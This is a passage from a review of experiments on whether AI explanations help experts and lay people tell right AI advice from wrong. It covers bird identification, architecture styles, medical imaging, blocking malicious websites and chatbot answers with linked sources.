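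Suppose an expert has correctly identified a Tennessee warbler, but the AI labels it an orange-crowned warbler and shows three photographs of that species. The AI picked those photographs because they look like the bird, so the expert sees three good matches for the AI's answer and none for their own. Photographs of Tennessee warblers might have matched just as well.

Mismatched images can expose the error instead. Morrison and Spitzer's team emphasise inconsistency because images of three different species make the AI look unsure, while three birds of the same species make it look certain. Some participants thought this way, including one who wanted the AI to use confident language when "all of the reference pictures match up" and no other species looked similar.

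But inconsistency is probably only part of the reason. When the AI was wrong and the images were incorrect, the three images showed a mixture of species in only 40% of cases. In the other 60%, all three showed the same species, which was different from the one the AI named. Some of these sets showed the true species, as with the Tennessee warbler, so an expert who recognised it had three pictures supporting their own answer. The experts may have kept their answers because they saw evidence against the AI's label as well as inconsistent images.

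*PCNN* (2023) supports this account. It argues that showing examples only from the predicted species often leads people to accept a wrong label, because those examples look so much like the photograph. It proposes showing one example from each of several species the AI considers likely. In an experiment with 60 users, this reduced overreliance and raised users' accuracy by almost ten percentage points compared with showing examples from the predicted species alone.

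The remedy resembles Fok and Weld's prediction that, in a maze with three exits, users need to see the route to each exit, not just the one the AI chose. Identifying a bird also means ruling out the alternatives. Three pictures of one species support only that candidate, so the user has to remember what the others look like. An expert may be able to do this, but the 29% figure suggests that a good match on the screen often outweighs what they remember.

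The researchers compared explanations that the system had produced for different birds, rather than pairing both correct and incorrect images with the same photograph, which weakens the comparison. If the three most similar images all belong to the wrong species, the bird may really look like that species. Experts may then have been less sure of their first answer and more willing to give it up whatever the screen showed. Harder birds may therefore explain part of the difference between 57% and 29%. A cleaner test would show some experts correct images and others incorrect images for the same bird and the same wrong answer.

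The percentages are also based on few decisions. The 42 experts who saw images each received three wrong AI answers with correct images and three with incorrect images, giving 126 decisions of each kind. RSR counts only the birds that the experts had first named correctly. Experts in this group were right on about 46% of first attempts, so if the birds with wrong AI answers were typical, each percentage comes from roughly 58 decisions.

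### What non-experts did

Non-experts found the birds extremely hard to identify. Their first answers were right 6.3% of the time in the text group and 8.3% in the image group. The birds came from families such as warblers, wrens and sparrows, which contain many similar species.

The non-experts' RSR shows very little because it rests on so few decisions. In the image group, 25 non-experts made 300 first attempts and got about 25 right. If the AI got half of those birds wrong, about a dozen decisions remain for comparing correct with incorrect images. The text group had even fewer. In the 2024 analysis of that group, the estimated effect of expertise on RSR has a standard error of 592, which means the statistical model could not estimate the effect. This usually happens when one group never shows the behaviour. Both papers report that expertise did not significantly change the effect of correctness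 on RSR, but the experiment had almost no chance of detecting such a change.

RAIR is more informative for non-experts, because they were nearly always wrong at first and so had many chances to accept a good correction. In the image group, their RAIR was 26 points higher with correct images than with incorrect ones (p = 0.01). In the text group, the difference was three points (p = 0.68). A non-expert who sees three different birds under one label may conclude that the AI is wrong, even when its answer is right. It is harder to notice without a field guide that a text explanation gives the wrong head colour for a warbler.

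One sentence in the 2025 paper, which says that non-experts had a higher RAIR with incorrect explanations, appears to be a slip. The paper's own comparison of averages shows the 26-point advantage for correct images, and the 2024 analysis shows a difference in the same direction. Non-experts were also more accurate with correct images, giving 74 right answers out of 150, compared with 55 out of 150 with incorrect ones. The 2024 paper has a similar slip about RSR, where one sentence says that people rejected wrong advice more often when explanations were correct, although the paper's figures show the reverse.

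With correct images, non-experts scored 49.3%. Following the AI every time would have given them 50%, because the researchers chose birds so that the AI was right on half of them. People who can name one bird in 12 have little to lose by following such an AI. The correct images seem to have helped them mainly by removing a reason for doubt, which doesn't require being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Feng and colleagues' argument allows for this kind of gain among people without relevant knowledge.

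### How expertise changed the effects

The statistical analysis found two interactions involving expertise, both for RAIR. The first was with correctness, as correct explanations raised RAIR more for non-experts than for experts (coefficient −1.428, p = 0.001). RAIR cannot change by more than 1, so the coefficient is probably on a log-odds scale. If so, correct explanations changed the odds of accepting a good correction by a factor about four times as large for non-experts as for experts.

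The 2024 paper analysed text and images separately and found an interaction of about the same size in each (−1.00 for text and −1.04 for images). For experts, a direct comparison found that RAIR was 16 points higher with correct images (p = 0.10), but the regression implies that correct images made almost no difference. The finding that non-experts responded more strongly is therefore more certain than any exact account of how experts responded.

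The second interaction was between expertise and explanation type (1.372, p = 0.040). Experts had a higher RAIR with images than with text, while non-experts had a higher RAIR with text. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that images may make the task harder for non-experts, who have to make sense of four birds instead of one. An expert can recognise the species in the pictures and use them as evidence.

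This suggests that the same explanation can fit the task for one user and not another. An uncaptioned photograph of an orange-crowned warbler helps someone check the AI's answer only if they can see which details matter. Researchers may therefore need to specify the user to judge task fit, in which case the three conditions would not be fully separate. But the evidence concerns only whether users accepted good corrections. Explanation type had no such interaction with expertise for RSR, and final accuracy was slightly higher with text in both groups.

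The researchers also warn against comparing text and images directly. The two give different information, and an incorrect sentence contained a factual error, while an incorrect set of images conflicted with the label. The sentences were also often vague enough to fit several species, partly because the system had learned from crowd workers' descriptions. An ornithologist's detailed description might have affected experts differently. The bird results are consistent with earlier work, cited by Chen and colleagues in the tutoring study, in which misleading visual cues persuaded people more than errors in text did.

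Some explanations used confident wording such as "definitely", some used tentative wording such as "might be" and some were neutral, but neither RAIR nor RSR changed significantly with the wording. Yet 31 participants said afterwards that the wording should reflect how confident the AI was.

### Whether the explanations made people better

Experts with the AI did better than either they or the AI did alone, while non-experts gained far more but finished below the AI.

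| Group | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, text | 48.2% | 56.9% | 50% |
| Experts, images | 45.8% | 55.4% | 50% |
| Non-experts, text | 6.3% | 45.8% | 50% |
| Non-experts, images | 8.3% | 43.0% | 50% |

Only experts achieved complementary performance, which is consistent with the expertise condition. But every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed. Experts might have done just as well with the AI's answer alone. They also beat the AI whether the explanations they saw were correct or incorrect, so their advantage did not depend on explanations that matched the answer.

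The AI's 50% accuracy was also artificial. It had correctly classified about 86% of the test images (1,609 of 1,864) for the bird families in the study. Experts who used an 86% accurate AI in the same way would have beaten it only if they got about 98% of the birds right when its answer was right. This seems unlikely, given how readily people doubted right answers that came with mismatched images.

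The AI's accuracy also determines whether correct images would help experts overall. Suppose that experts can name 45.8% of birds unaided, that correct images raise their RAIR by 16 points and lower their RSR by 28, and that they never abandon a right answer when the AI agrees with them. For an AI that is right in a share *a* of cases, changing from incorrect to correct images alters their accuracy by

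0.542 × 0.16*a* − 0.458 × 0.28(1 − *a*).

The first term counts the extra corrections they accept, and the second counts the right answers they give up. The total is positive only if *a* is above about 0.60. With the 50% accurate AI in the experiment, correct images would lower experts' accuracy by about two percentage points. With an 86% accurate AI, they would raise it by nearly six points, even though experts would be much worse at resisting the AI's errors. The calculation is rough because the 16-point estimate is uncertain and real systems would produce correct images more often in some cases than in others. It does show that correct images, like a persuasive explanation, can lead experts to accept the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong.

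The opposing effects may also explain why the correctness of explanations had no significant effect on final accuracy in the 2025 regression, and why that effect did not differ significantly between experts and non-experts. The averages fit Baer and colleagues' description of the study as finding that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts, but the regression does not establish this. The effects on RAIR and RSR are better supported than any effect on final accuracy.

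### How far the experiment tests the claim

The study included experts and non-experts and used two types of explanation, each in correct and incorrect versions. Of these three factors, only expertise corresponds closely to one of the three conditions, so the study does not fully test all three, although its design looks much like the eight-group experiment that would.

The researchers did not choose text and images to compare good task fit with poor fit. They also did not measure how much easier either made it to check an answer, for example by timing how long people took to confirm a species. The effect of explanation type depended on the user's expertise, which is a reason to measure fit separately for each kind of user, but this result does not show what happens when an explanation does not fit the task.

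Correctness is an even poorer measure of faithfulness, because the researchers did not examine how the AI reached its answer. For images, the same program selected both the correct and incorrect sets by comparing features extracted from each photograph. This procedure does not make a matching set more faithful than a mismatched one. If the AI relied on similar features, a mismatched set may have accurately shown that the photograph resembled several species, or one that the AI did not name.

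For example, the AI misidentified a Tennessee warbler, even though the most similar images in its data were all of that species. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem assumes that a model's prediction already makes the best use of all the information inside the model. Here, the extracted features seem to have supported a better answer than the one the AI gave, so an explanation based on them could help a knowledgeable user catch the error. Expertise and a faithful explanation would then work together, but the study would have recorded the explanation as incorrect.

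The result refutes the idea that experts are safe as long as an explanation accurately describes the answer it accompanies, but not the claim that faithfulness helps. When the AI identifies the wrong species, an accurate description of that species supports the wrong answer. *Fool Me Once?* found the same pattern among clinicians.

Some of the other findings are less certain because the researchers tested 18 hypotheses in the 2025 paper and counted results as significant at p < 0.1. At that threshold, about two of the 18 would pass by chance if none were true. The p-value for the main result for experts is far below 0.1. Some results about people's preference for words or pictures are closer to the threshold, such as the interaction between this preference and explanation type for RSR (p = 0.081). The researchers also acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether such preferences are a valid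 way to classify people. The photographs lacked information that experienced birders normally use, such as location and habitat. With it, the experts might have kept more of their correct answers.

### What people learn from incorrect explanations

People who use an AI repeatedly may also learn from its explanations, including the wrong ones. To test this, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 lay people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings without AI, then 12 under one of four conditions, then six more without AI. For the middle 12, one group had no AI support, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw the answer with an incorrect explanation.

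The AI's answer was always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers instructed it to write some that didn't match the answer. These incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the photograph but described features of the other styles. After the last test, participants explained each style in their own words, and a language model scored their explanations against reference descriptions.

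| Group of 40 | Accuracy during the main task | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for explaining the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the main task, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly worse than people who saw only the answer. The answer shown with an incorrect explanation was always right, but people sometimes rejected it, presumably because the explanation did not fit what they could see or had read about the styles.

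The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. The researchers write in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, and Baer and colleagues cite the paper for that finding. But the nine-point difference in later unaided accuracy between correct and incorrect explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and the researchers conclude in their results section that the data do not support this hypothesis.

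The first test gives another reason for doubt. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points between the first and last tests for people with correct explanations, and by 11.2 points for those with incorrect ones. Subtracting these gains from the last test scores shows that the first group began at about 59% and the second at about 52%. Chance could easily produce such a difference between groups of 40, but it means that roughly seven of the nine points separating the groups on the last test existed before anyone saw the AI. This initial difference may also account for part of the difference during the main task.

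People given incorrect explanations therefore seem to have learned to recognise the styles almost as well as the other participants did. They had seen 12 correctly labelled buildings, and could have learned from the labels while ignoring the explanations.

Their understanding of the styles suffered more clearly. They scored lower when explaining the styles than people who had seen only the answer (p = 0.046). The differences from people with correct explanations (p = 0.104) and from people with no AI were smaller and not significant. Someone can apparently learn to label a building correctly while learning the wrong reasons why it is Art Deco. That could matter later, when they judge an AI's reasons by what they believe about the styles. The study took about 15 minutes, so it cannot show whether such mistaken beliefs would grow or fade with longer use.

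## Professionals with explanations: medical images and malicious websites

Many of the bird experts were hobbyists. Doctors and security specialists train for years, and their mistakes, unlike a misidentified bird, can harm people. If expertise is enough to make explanations useful, explanations should help these professionals in experiments.

### Chest X-rays with text, heatmaps or both

The 85 participants in *Fool Me Once?* were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to question the AI but might still need its help.

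Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice came alone for 20 of the X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but one classifier produced all the advice. The researchers chose cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. They doubled the pay of the top fifth of participants to encourage effort.

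A language model trained on radiology reports wrote the explanations, using the X-ray's features and the finding the classifier had already chosen. Three radiologists then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its information was factually correct, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from faithfulness. The researchers divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, which gives four combinations.

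| AI's advice | Explanation | The paper's term | Example of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | More correct | Convincing | Pneumonia |
| Right | Less correct | Confusing | Aspiration (inhaled food or liquid) |
| Wrong | More correct | Misleading | Bleeding into the air sacs |
| Wrong | Less correct | Revealing | Partial collapse of a lung |

Wrong advice can come with a correct explanation. For example, the AI may diagnose pneumonia and correctly describe a hazy patch in the image that has another cause.

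Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong advice, and explanations that matched the advice (convincing or revealing) from those that did not.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text, compared with heatmap | −6.2 |
| Wrong advice | Text, compared with both | −7.3 |
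| Right advice, less correct explanation | Text, compared with heatmap | +6.6 |
| Right advice, less correct explanation | Text, compared with both | +5.7 |
| Explanation matches advice | Both, compared with text | +7.1 |
| Explanation matches advice | Both, compared with heatmap | +4.5 |
| Explanation does not match advice | Heatmap, compared with no explanation | −4.9 |
| Explanation does not match advice | Both, compared with no explanation | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |

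Text explanations alone were persuasive. Participants who saw them agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The extra agreement helped when the advice was right and the explanation poor, but did harm when the advice was wrong. When wrong advice came with a more correct text explanation, participants agreed with it 10.1 percentage points more often than when they saw no explanation.

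The combination of text and heatmap did best when explanations matched the advice. Its advantage over no explanation was statistically significant, though the paper gives it as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another. The researchers suggest that participants used both sources together to judge whether the AI was right. For instance, a participant could check whether the heatmap marked the part of the lung that the text described.

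Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked text explanations first and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two gave advice of equal quality.

### Why matching is hard to arrange

The rule that explanations help when they are right about right advice and wrong about wrong advice describes which cases went well, but it is harder to use as a design principle. To follow it, a developer would need to know which advice is correct, and could then withhold the incorrect advice.

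The correctness of an explanation tends to match the correctness of the advice to some extent even if nobody plans it, because a model that misreads an image is likely to describe it badly too. In the study, explanations for wrong advice usually contained much less correct information than explanations for right advice. In a hospital, explanations that reveal whether the advice is right might therefore be more common than misleading ones. But the researchers selected cases to spread the correctness ratings as evenly as possible, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefits would outweigh the harm in ordinary use. It also cannot show complementary performance, because participants never worked without the AI.

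The result shows that training in a subject does not protect people from a misleading explanation. Clinicians found wrong advice more convincing when it came with a true description of the X-ray. Well-matched photographs had a similar effect on bird experts.

### A pneumonia detector that looked at age

An earlier and larger study, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, gave clinicians a better chance to spot the AI's errors because its explanations pointed to something plainly irrelevant. At the time, regulators hoped that clinicians who could see a model's logic would notice its flaws. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes US Food and Drug Administration guidance that asked developers to make that logic as transparent as possible.

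The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

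Two cases came without AI, to measure how well participants did alone, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The other six had AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density.

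The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Without AI, participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| AI's predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

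The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that interval, they would have recovered less than two-thirds of the loss. With the standard model, the small advantage of heatmaps could easily be due to chance, because the two intervals overlap so much.

Most of the harm came from a loss of specificity, the ability to rule out conditions a patient does not have. Clinicians accepted diagnoses they should have rejected, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

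### Why the heatmaps did not expose the bias

Jabbour had expected the explanations to work. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, she said the team had made them obvious by showing the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the condition. Fok and Weld had used almost the same example, a highlight outside the lung that should make a user doubt a diagnosis of lung cancer, but when researchers tested this kind of explanation, most of the harm remained.

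Doctors can recognise an irrelevant highlight. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, they rated a model much lower when its heatmap marked the wrong part of an X-ray. But those doctors had been asked to judge the model and had little besides the heatmap to judge it by. The hospital clinicians had to diagnose a patient and also had symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray to consider, so they could look at the heatmap without asking what it implied about the model.

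Jabbour gave a related reason in the University of Michigan's account: clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The explanation highlights a collarbone but doesn't state that the model is guessing the patient's age. A clinician must know that the colours mark what influenced the prediction, notice that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that this prediction deserves no weight. Someone who thinks the colours are decorative, or that they show roughly where the disease is, will fail at the first step.

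A wrong prediction may also have seemed reasonable, because pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for an 80-year-old with respiratory failure and would not always conflict with the rest of the case. Three cases are also too few for most people to notice that a model keeps giving old patients the same diagnosis.

The participants' kind of expertise may also have mattered. They treated patients but did not specialise in reading X-rays, and the researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better. This leaves room for only a narrow defence of the expertise condition, because people don't need to be radiologists to know that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

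### What researchers tried next

In a follow-up to the *JAMA* study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding potentially harmful AI predictions instead of explaining them. It compared 259 clinicians working alone, with all of the AI's predictions, or with the potentially harmful ones withheld. The AI assessed patients for the same three conditions as in the earlier study. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, but made clinicians miss more conditions.

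This was a favourable test because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to estimate which predictions were likely to be wrong, and would sometimes hide correct ones.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked where 19 intensive-care doctors looked as they prescribed treatment in a hospital simulation suite, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Some of the suggestions were unsafe. The doctors responded differently to safe and unsafe advice, but explanations did not keep them from following the unsafe advice. There was no relation between how useful they said the explanations were and how much they looked at them. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it suggests that hospitals should not judge explanations by asking doctors whether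 they find them useful.

By 2026, researchers had also tested explanations written by language models for diagnosing skin disease. TechFeed describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students tried to tell apart four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. Another 623 lay people tried to distinguish melanomas from moles. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong AI advice did not mislead the clinicians, who did best with a prediction and no explanation. The lay people became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They also found vague explanations more convincing.

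The clinicians in that study resisted wrong advice better than those in *Fool Me Once?*, perhaps because the tasks and AI systems differed. Expertise did not make written explanations reliably helpful in either study.

### Marks on brain scans

The best medical evidence in favour of explanations comes from scans of the head. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a study with the same design and number of participants, almost certainly the same trial. Although the *Lancet* paper is recent, the participants read the scans between February and August 2023.

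Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (medical trainees and doctors from other specialities) took part. Everyone looked for bleeding inside the skull in the same 50 cases on three occasions, in random order: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). With that increase, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time would reach about 73%. Readers also became more confident and rated annotated advice as more useful than the prediction alone.

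This figure compares annotated advice with no advice, so it combines the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction itself. It also covers only the cases in which the AI was right, where a reader who accepted all the advice without checking it would have scored 100%.

More relevantly, Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly in harder cases with bleeding. People can only reject advice they have received, so underreliance must have fallen relative to predictions shown without annotations. This is evidence that the annotations helped people accept good advice.

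The annotations reduced underreliance, but a merely persuasive explanation would have done so too. To show that they helped people tell good advice from bad, one would also need to know that they did not lead readers to accept more of the wrong advice.

Underreliance did more damage than overreliance in this trial partly because the AI was right in 40 of the 50 cases and wrong in ten. Rejecting 15% of the right advice would lead to six mistakes, as many as following 60% of the wrong advice. But the problem does not seem limited to brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance*, which tested over 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnosis, also found that neglecting good advice was more common and more serious than following bad advice. AI advice raised participants' average accuracy by only two percentage points.

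### Which conditions the brain scans met

The trial does not suggest that people need the radiologists' expertise to benefit from annotations. Novices in particular found annotations more useful than the bare prediction. In a 2023 study of chest X-rays, also led by Susanne Gaube, annotations on correct advice clearly helped doctors from internal and emergency medicine, while radiologists gained little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports the researchers' view that such doctors may benefit especially from this kind of software. These doctors knew some medicine but had more to gain than the specialists, which fits Chen, Feng and colleagues' argument that explanations help most when people know something about a task but not the answer.

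Task fit was probably good. A head scan consists of many images, and a small bleed is easy to overlook. Once a mark shows where to look, the reader can decide whether that spot is blood, much as people could check a highlighted path through a maze.

However, a mark can only support the claim that there is a bleed. If the AI reports no bleeding, there is nothing to mark, so the reader has to search the whole scan again to be sure. That may be why the benefit was clearest in difficult cases with bleeding.

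Correct annotated advice shortened reading by an estimated 1.81 seconds compared with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Checking the marks took time, and readers who accepted them without checking would probably have finished sooner, so the lack of a clear speedup need not count against the annotations.

The trial measured diagnosis, confidence, reading time and perceived usefulness, so it provides no evidence about faithfulness. As with the mazes, the reader could check the mark equally well however it was produced. The brain-scan trial is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of task fit than for the three-part claim.

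Heatmaps helped brain surgeons less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The comparison with annotations is loose, because the tasks differed and the surgeons saw the three conditions in a fixed order. But most of the gain came from the prediction, and anyone comparing only 82.5% with 88.5% would have wrongly attributed it to the heatmap.

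Average results can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but the sonographers responded differently to its explanations. The same explanation can evidently suit some professionals and not others who do the same job.

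### Deciding which websites to block

Security teams block web domains that criminals use to steal passwords or spread malicious software. If they miss one, people may be harmed, and if they block a legitimate domain, its users lose access. Like doctors, they work with incomplete evidence, but they examine technical signs rather than images.

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested 139 people on this task, comparing AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations did not improve performance. They also did not increase the effort people felt they were making, so extra mental work is not an obvious reason why the explanations didn't help.

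Users with security knowledge trusted the system less after using it with explanations, and their performance did not improve. Lower trust can be appropriate if a system is unreliable, but the lack of improvement suggests that the explanations did not teach these users which advice to reject.

Roch and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that people judged domains by their own criteria, and that seeing how the AI separated malicious domains from safe ones may have introduced doubt. Suppose an AI recommends blocking a domain because someone registered it three days ago. An analyst may prefer to know who registered it and what else that person owns. The analyst learns from the explanation that the AI uses a cruder test, but doesn't get the information that would settle the question.

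This result complicates an optimistic reading of Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory. The security users apparently compared the AI's reasons with their own knowledge, but, as Fok and Weld point out, an AI can be right for a bad reason. An analyst who knows that new domains are often harmless still has to find out whether a particular new domain is harmless.

The form of an explanation can still matter in security work. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared ways of presenting explanations to analysts and found that the choice affected the accuracy of their decisions, their workload and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. This is consistent with the result for malicious domains, because one style of explanation can be better than another even if neither is better than an answer with no explanation.

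### Possible causes of the failures

Unfaithful explanations cannot account for all of these results. In the *JAMA* study, the heatmaps highlighted the bones that the model was using to estimate age, so they were faithful about this shortcut. If they had highlighted the lungs instead, clinicians would have had even less chance of noticing it. Faithfulness may have mattered more in *Fool Me Once?*, where the language model wrote its text to support a finding that the classifier had already chosen. This can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, but the study did not test how often the text reflected the classifier's reasons.

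Time pressure doesn't convincingly explain these failures either. The participants in *Fool Me Once?* worked online with enforced breaks and a bonus for accuracy. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both kinds, so they did spend some time on the explanations. The *JAMA* clinicians were answering a survey, with no patient waiting. A busy ward would probably make matters worse.

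Even people with enough time can spend it on the wrong thing. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations drew security professionals' attention away from the original signal, shifting their mental work to judging the AI's account of the evidence rather than removing it. The professionals also decided when to overrule the AI based partly on whether they could defend the decision later.

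Poor task fit explains more of the pattern. A mark on a possible bleed gives the reader a specific place to check, but a heatmap of an X-ray leaves the clinician to make the diagnosis, and the security users had to fall back on their own criteria. Simkute (2024) reached a similar view in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* after reviewing research on experts, who often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. However, attributing the results to task fit is partly hindsight, because none of these experiments measured how much easier the explanations made it to check an answer.

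The *JAMA* result is also hard to explain by task fit. The heatmaps did not help clinicians verify a diagnosis, but they gave them a good reason to ignore the prediction and rely on their own judgement, which was right 73% of the time. Doing so would have avoided the loss in accuracy entirely. Many clinicians seem not to have known that a model can base a diagnosis on an irrelevant feature, or that a highlighted bone may be a sign of this.

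That is knowledge of AI, which the three-part claim leaves out. Simkute describes a growing gap between newer experts, who understand AI better but know less about their field, and older ones, for whom the reverse is true. If she is right, the clinicians who can best recognise a bad medical reason may be the least likely to notice one in the heatmap.

Researchers could test this by repeating the *JAMA* study and giving half of the participants a short lesson on what heatmaps show and how models pick up shortcuts. Some cases would need a sound model, so that clinicians who came to distrust all AI advice would lose as much accuracy on those cases as they gained on the others. If the lesson helped participants reject the biased predictions and keep the good ones, domain expertise would be too narrow a condition for explanations to help, because users would also need to understand the explanations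 and how models fail.

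## Language model answers to factual questions: explanations and sources

Someone who asks a chatbot what share of South Americans live in Brazil can look up the answer, whereas a clinician cannot look up whether a patient has pneumonia. Chatbots often link to web sources as well as giving explanations, so users can judge an answer by the model's reasons or by a page that someone else wrote. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They use "explanation" to mean the details a model gives to support its answer, whether or not those details describe how the model reached it.

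### Watching people use ChatGPT

In the first study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves. They accepted 33 of the 34 first answers that ChatGPT got right and 9 of the 13 it got wrong.

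Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One person accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. Others became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, for example by stating that Paris had hosted more Olympics than Tokyo and also that each had hosted two.

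### Right and wrong answers, with and without support

Sixteen people were too few to measure how much sources or contradictions help, so Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Every question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew the right one.

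Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once. Participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right.

The researchers chose Theta's answers in advance. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

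| What came with Theta's answer | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 17.2% of participants rejected it, compared with 21.8% without one. Taken alone, this 4.6-point difference could be due to chance. But explanations clearly increased agreement with right answers, and the researchers found no sign that this effect differed between right and wrong answers.

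Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The increase for right answers was not significant on its own, but the effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002).

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could still prefer to show explanations with the links. Adding an explanation to the links raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better model, they would be more accurate with both than with links alone whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, users would score about 74% with both and 69% with links alone, but they would catch fewer of the model's errors with both.

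### Why links helped people tell the difference

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Explanations without links averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Evidently, people who didn't know the subject could not tell a good argument from a bad one when ChatGPT wrote both fluently. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after reading an explanation, even when the answer was wrong.

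Users can check an answer against a linked page without already knowing the subject, because the page's information does not depend on the model's answer. They only need to read and compare. Someone who doesn't know Brazil's population can still notice that the page gives a different figure from the model's. Forty-five participants later wrote that they had rejected an answer when it conflicted with the sources.

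### Contradictions that anyone can notice

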